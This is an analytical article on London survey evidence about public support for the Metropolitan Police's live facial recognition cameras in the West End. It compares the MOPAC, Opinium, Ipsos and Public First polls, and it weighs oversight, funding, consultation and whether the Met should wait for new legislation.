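Rowley said in June that "around 80 per cent of Londoners" supported the use of LFR. The Metropolitan Police release did not name a survey, but Chiswick had told Reuters a month earlier that the figure came from "quarterly surveys". She almost certainly meant MOPAC's Public Attitude Survey. The Met's annual report used that survey to claim that four in five Londoners supported LFR in early 2025, and that support was as high as 85% for several specific uses, according to Jacques.

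Interviewers for the survey visit more than 19,000 Londoners at home each year, about 600 in every borough, so chance alone should move the yearly results by only about one percentage point. But the survey covers only London residents, and many of the people on Oxford Street live outside the city.

The survey's wording is more of a problem. According to the questionnaire, MOPAC's *Public Attitude Survey (PAS) Q4 2025-26*, interviewers first tell people that LFR "helps to prevent and detect crime by locating known offenders" or people at risk of harm, and that the system immediately deletes the image of anyone who doesn't match. They then ask about three purposes: identifying people who commit violent or other serious offences, finding people wanted by the courts, and finding people who are a risk to themselves.

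This introduction presents the benefits as fact. Interviewers don't mention false alerts or ask about shoplifting suspects or static cameras. The result is good evidence that most Londoners want police to use LFR to catch violent criminals if it works as described, but weaker evidence that they want cameras on lampposts in the West End.

The figure has also fallen. In the year to June 2026, 77% of Londoners supported using LFR to identify violent criminals, down seven points from a year earlier, according to MOPAC's *Public Voice Performance Overview*. That drop is much too large to be chance in a survey of this size. Rowley spoke before that year was over, and "around 80" is still a fair rounding, but he presented public confidence as "clear" without mentioning the decline.

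Falling trust in the police may explain part of the fall in support for live facial recognition (LFR). In October 2025 the BBC broadcast an undercover investigation of officers at Charing Cross police station, on the edge of the West End, and trust in the Met dropped sharply for about three months. In Westminster, trust fell ten points to 70% in the year to March 2026. Across London, however, trust fell only four points in the year to June, less than support for LFR did, so there are probably other causes too.

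Support has varied between ethnic groups. In late 2022, 80% of Londoners supported using LFR to identify serious criminals, according to MOPAC. Support was five points lower among Black Londoners, eight points lower among people of mixed ethnicity and seven points higher among Asian Londoners. These results predate most of the evidence that Black people account for a large share of the Met's false alerts.

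### The survey behind the worried headlines

In a survey that Opinium carried out for Face Int, which sells facial verification, 66% of Londoners called facial recognition a step towards a surveillance society. Computer Weekly cited the survey in June. The poll Jaffer reported in August, under a headline about most Londoners having concerns, is almost certainly the same one, as both articles contain the same quotation from Face Int's chief executive, Tony Kounnis. *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, 2026) had already reported some of the national results in May.

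*UK poll finds strong support for facial recognition* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK adults online and weighted the results to match the population. About 13% of the UK's population lives in London, so unless Opinium recruited extra Londoners, the London figures come from about 260 people and have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

Among Londoners, 70% supported some police use of facial recognition. Two thirds worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people, and 62% worried about how images of faces would be stored. Half saw a risk of racial bias, and 72% wanted the public to have a say in how the technology is used. Tarre's and Jaffer's headlines both describe this survey accurately but give opposite impressions of it.

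Face Int markets itself as "privacy-first", so a result showing both demand for the technology and concern about privacy suits its business. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the questions covered facial recognition in general, and people thinking of retrospective searches or passport gates may have answered differently from those thinking of street cameras. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* notes that earlier surveys of police use had a similar weakness.

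Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* found that 64% of people supported government plans to pay for 40 more LFR vans to scan faces in town centres and high-crime areas, and 17% opposed them. Support may have been lower than in MOPAC's survey because the question was more specific and mentioned public spending and scanning faces, though Ipsos also surveyed the whole country.

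On the day of Rowley's speech, the Police Foundation, a think tank and his partner for the event, published a poll in which 81% of Londoners supported the police "adopting new technology". This figure could easily be mistaken for Rowley's, but the published summary contains no result about LFR. *New Polling for the Police Foundation* (Walkden, 2026) reports that Public First questioned 1,041 people online between 19 and 22 June.

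| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPAC, year to June 2026 | Londoners | LFR to identify violent criminals | 77% |
| Jaffer, reporting Opinium | Londoners | Some police use of facial recognition | 70% |
| Tarre, reporting Opinium | UK adults | Facial recognition by police and security forces | 73% |
| Ipsos | Britons | 40 more LFR vans | 64% |
| Public First, June 2026 | Londoners | New police technology of any kind | 81% |

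### How people can both support LFR and worry about it

If 70% of Londoners support some police use of facial recognition and 66% see it as a step towards a surveillance society, at least 36% must hold both views, because the two shares add up to 136%. The views are compatible, since someone can want police to use the technology to catch a rapist and still fear what else they might do with it.

The wording of a question also affects which of these thoughts comes to mind. In the Public First poll, only 33% of Londoners supported police use of AI "generally" and 40% opposed it, but at least 60% supported nearly every specific use the pollsters described. MOPAC asks about using LFR for specific, popular purposes, while many of Opinium's questions were about risks.

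The Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026) gives more detail about people's reasons. Researchers spoke to 36 Londoners in three groups in June. ANPR and CCTV caused little concern, while LFR provoked the most debate. Most participants leaned towards accepting surveillance if it made people safer, but they were less supportive when they discussed specific public places, indefinite storage of data or new purposes. One participant saw a need for the technology but said that "blanket use of it everywhere in the city isn't right".

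One of the groups was especially relaxed about LFR, even though its members didn't fully understand that police delete the scans of people who don't match. They didn't trust statistics alone and wanted to hear about real cases in which LFR had worked. Better information might therefore increase support, at least among people like them. All three groups wanted a person to remain responsible for decisions. Thirty-six people can't represent London, but their views fit the surveys well. Public support seems real, and seems to depend on limits that the Met has only partly explained for the West End.

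### Who decides and who pays

The Met chooses the sites, writes the policy, draws up the watchlists and authorises its own deployments. The Mayor, Sadiq Khan, sets the force's budget and priorities and oversees it through MOPAC, but he does not direct individual police operations. In July he appeared to confirm at City Hall that LFR would come to Oxford Street, according to Jaffer. His spokesperson said he wanted police to be open about where, when, why and how they used it.

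Garbett had recommended that the Mayor press for a law restricting LFR to the most serious and urgent crimes. MOPAC (2026) replied on 9 April in a letter published by the Greater London Authority. It cited assurance from the National Physical Laboratory about bias, but the laboratory's test was too small to settle whether the system is biased at the Met's current threshold.

The London Assembly, which scrutinises the Mayor, voted 14 to 3 on 2 July to support LFR when police use it lawfully and transparently. Members asked Khan and Rowley to write to every borough council "to reassure them" about the technology and ask whether they supported it locally (London Assembly, *Mayor should gauge London Boroughs' support for Live Facial Recognition*, 2026). A letter that begins by reassuring councils is not a very neutral way to ask for their views. The motion does not bind the Met or propose that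 a council's refusal should stop a deployment.

Westminster City Council publicly supports live facial recognition. It has offered to help with equipment and permissions, which may give it some influence over where cameras go. Two business improvement districts, New West End Company and Heart of London Business Alliance, also support the technology. Firms in these districts pay a compulsory levy approved by ballot.

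Neither the cost of the West End scheme nor the final source of the money is public. New West End Company was exploring funding in June but is not known to have committed any money to the cameras. Its £23 million is for security in general. The Home Office has set aside £11.6 million for live facial recognition nationally, according to Computer Weekly, but it is unclear whether any of that will pay for these cameras.

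Business funding could save taxpayers money, and the firms that contribute would benefit from less theft. It could also draw police attention towards places that can pay. A poorer high street with as much crime may not have a business group able to buy cameras. If companies do contribute, the Met could reduce this concern by publishing the agreement and stating that donors have no say over sites, hours or watchlists.

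### Consultation

There is no known public consultation of residents, workers or visitors about the West End cameras, and the Met's announcement did not mention one. The Home Office consulted the public last winter about a new national law, not about these sites. MOPAC's survey measures opinion across London but does not let people comment on a particular camera.

The Met assesses the effect on the community before a deployment, but its account of local support has been disputed before. In 2024 it claimed that most Lewisham residents supported live facial recognition. Big Brother Watch's *Met Police is challenged on its claim of getting community support* (2024) reports Jake Hurfurt's reply that the Met's assessment "doesn't demonstrate very good engagement at all" and that many local councillors were unhappy.

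Consulting visitors would be harder, since Oxford Street has no fixed population. The Met could still publish the proposed sites and hours, invite comments for a few weeks and interview people on the street. Surveys show high support, so it would probably meet little opposition, although Soho residents might want different limits from shoppers who come once a year.

### Whether to wait for the new law

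Liberty says the Met should not introduce more LFR until the government's promised legal framework is in place. Its director, Akiko Hart, told Foot in June that the force should also pause its existing use. Coulson of Big Brother Watch accused the police of "rushing ahead" under their own rules. The case for waiting is that Parliament should decide how much of this surveillance is acceptable before police build the equipment for it. A restrictive law would be harder to pass once the cameras were in place, the money was spent and police could cite arrests.

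One argument for going ahead is that the High Court has found the Met's policy lawful. Another is that the new law may take a year or more, and the cameras might help the Met find some people wanted for serious offences before then. Rowley also argues that criminals adopt new technology quickly and that police must keep up. Finally, a camera on a lamppost is easy to take down if Parliament later forbids it.

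If the Met delayed only the static cameras, it could keep using vans in Westminster, where they led to 147 arrests in 2025. Even if static cameras would have doubled that number, a year's delay would mean about 150 fewer LFR arrests, and officers would make some of those anyway. Hart's full pause would reduce LFR arrests much more, since the Met made 1,130 across London last year.

Waiting for the law before installing static cameras therefore looks like a fairly low-risk precaution, though a few of those 150 people could be dangerous. The case for waiting is weaker if the cameras really would be removed under a stricter law. The Met could make a promise to remove them more credible by setting an end date for the scheme, or by committing to justify each site again in public once the law takes effect. It is not known to have done either.
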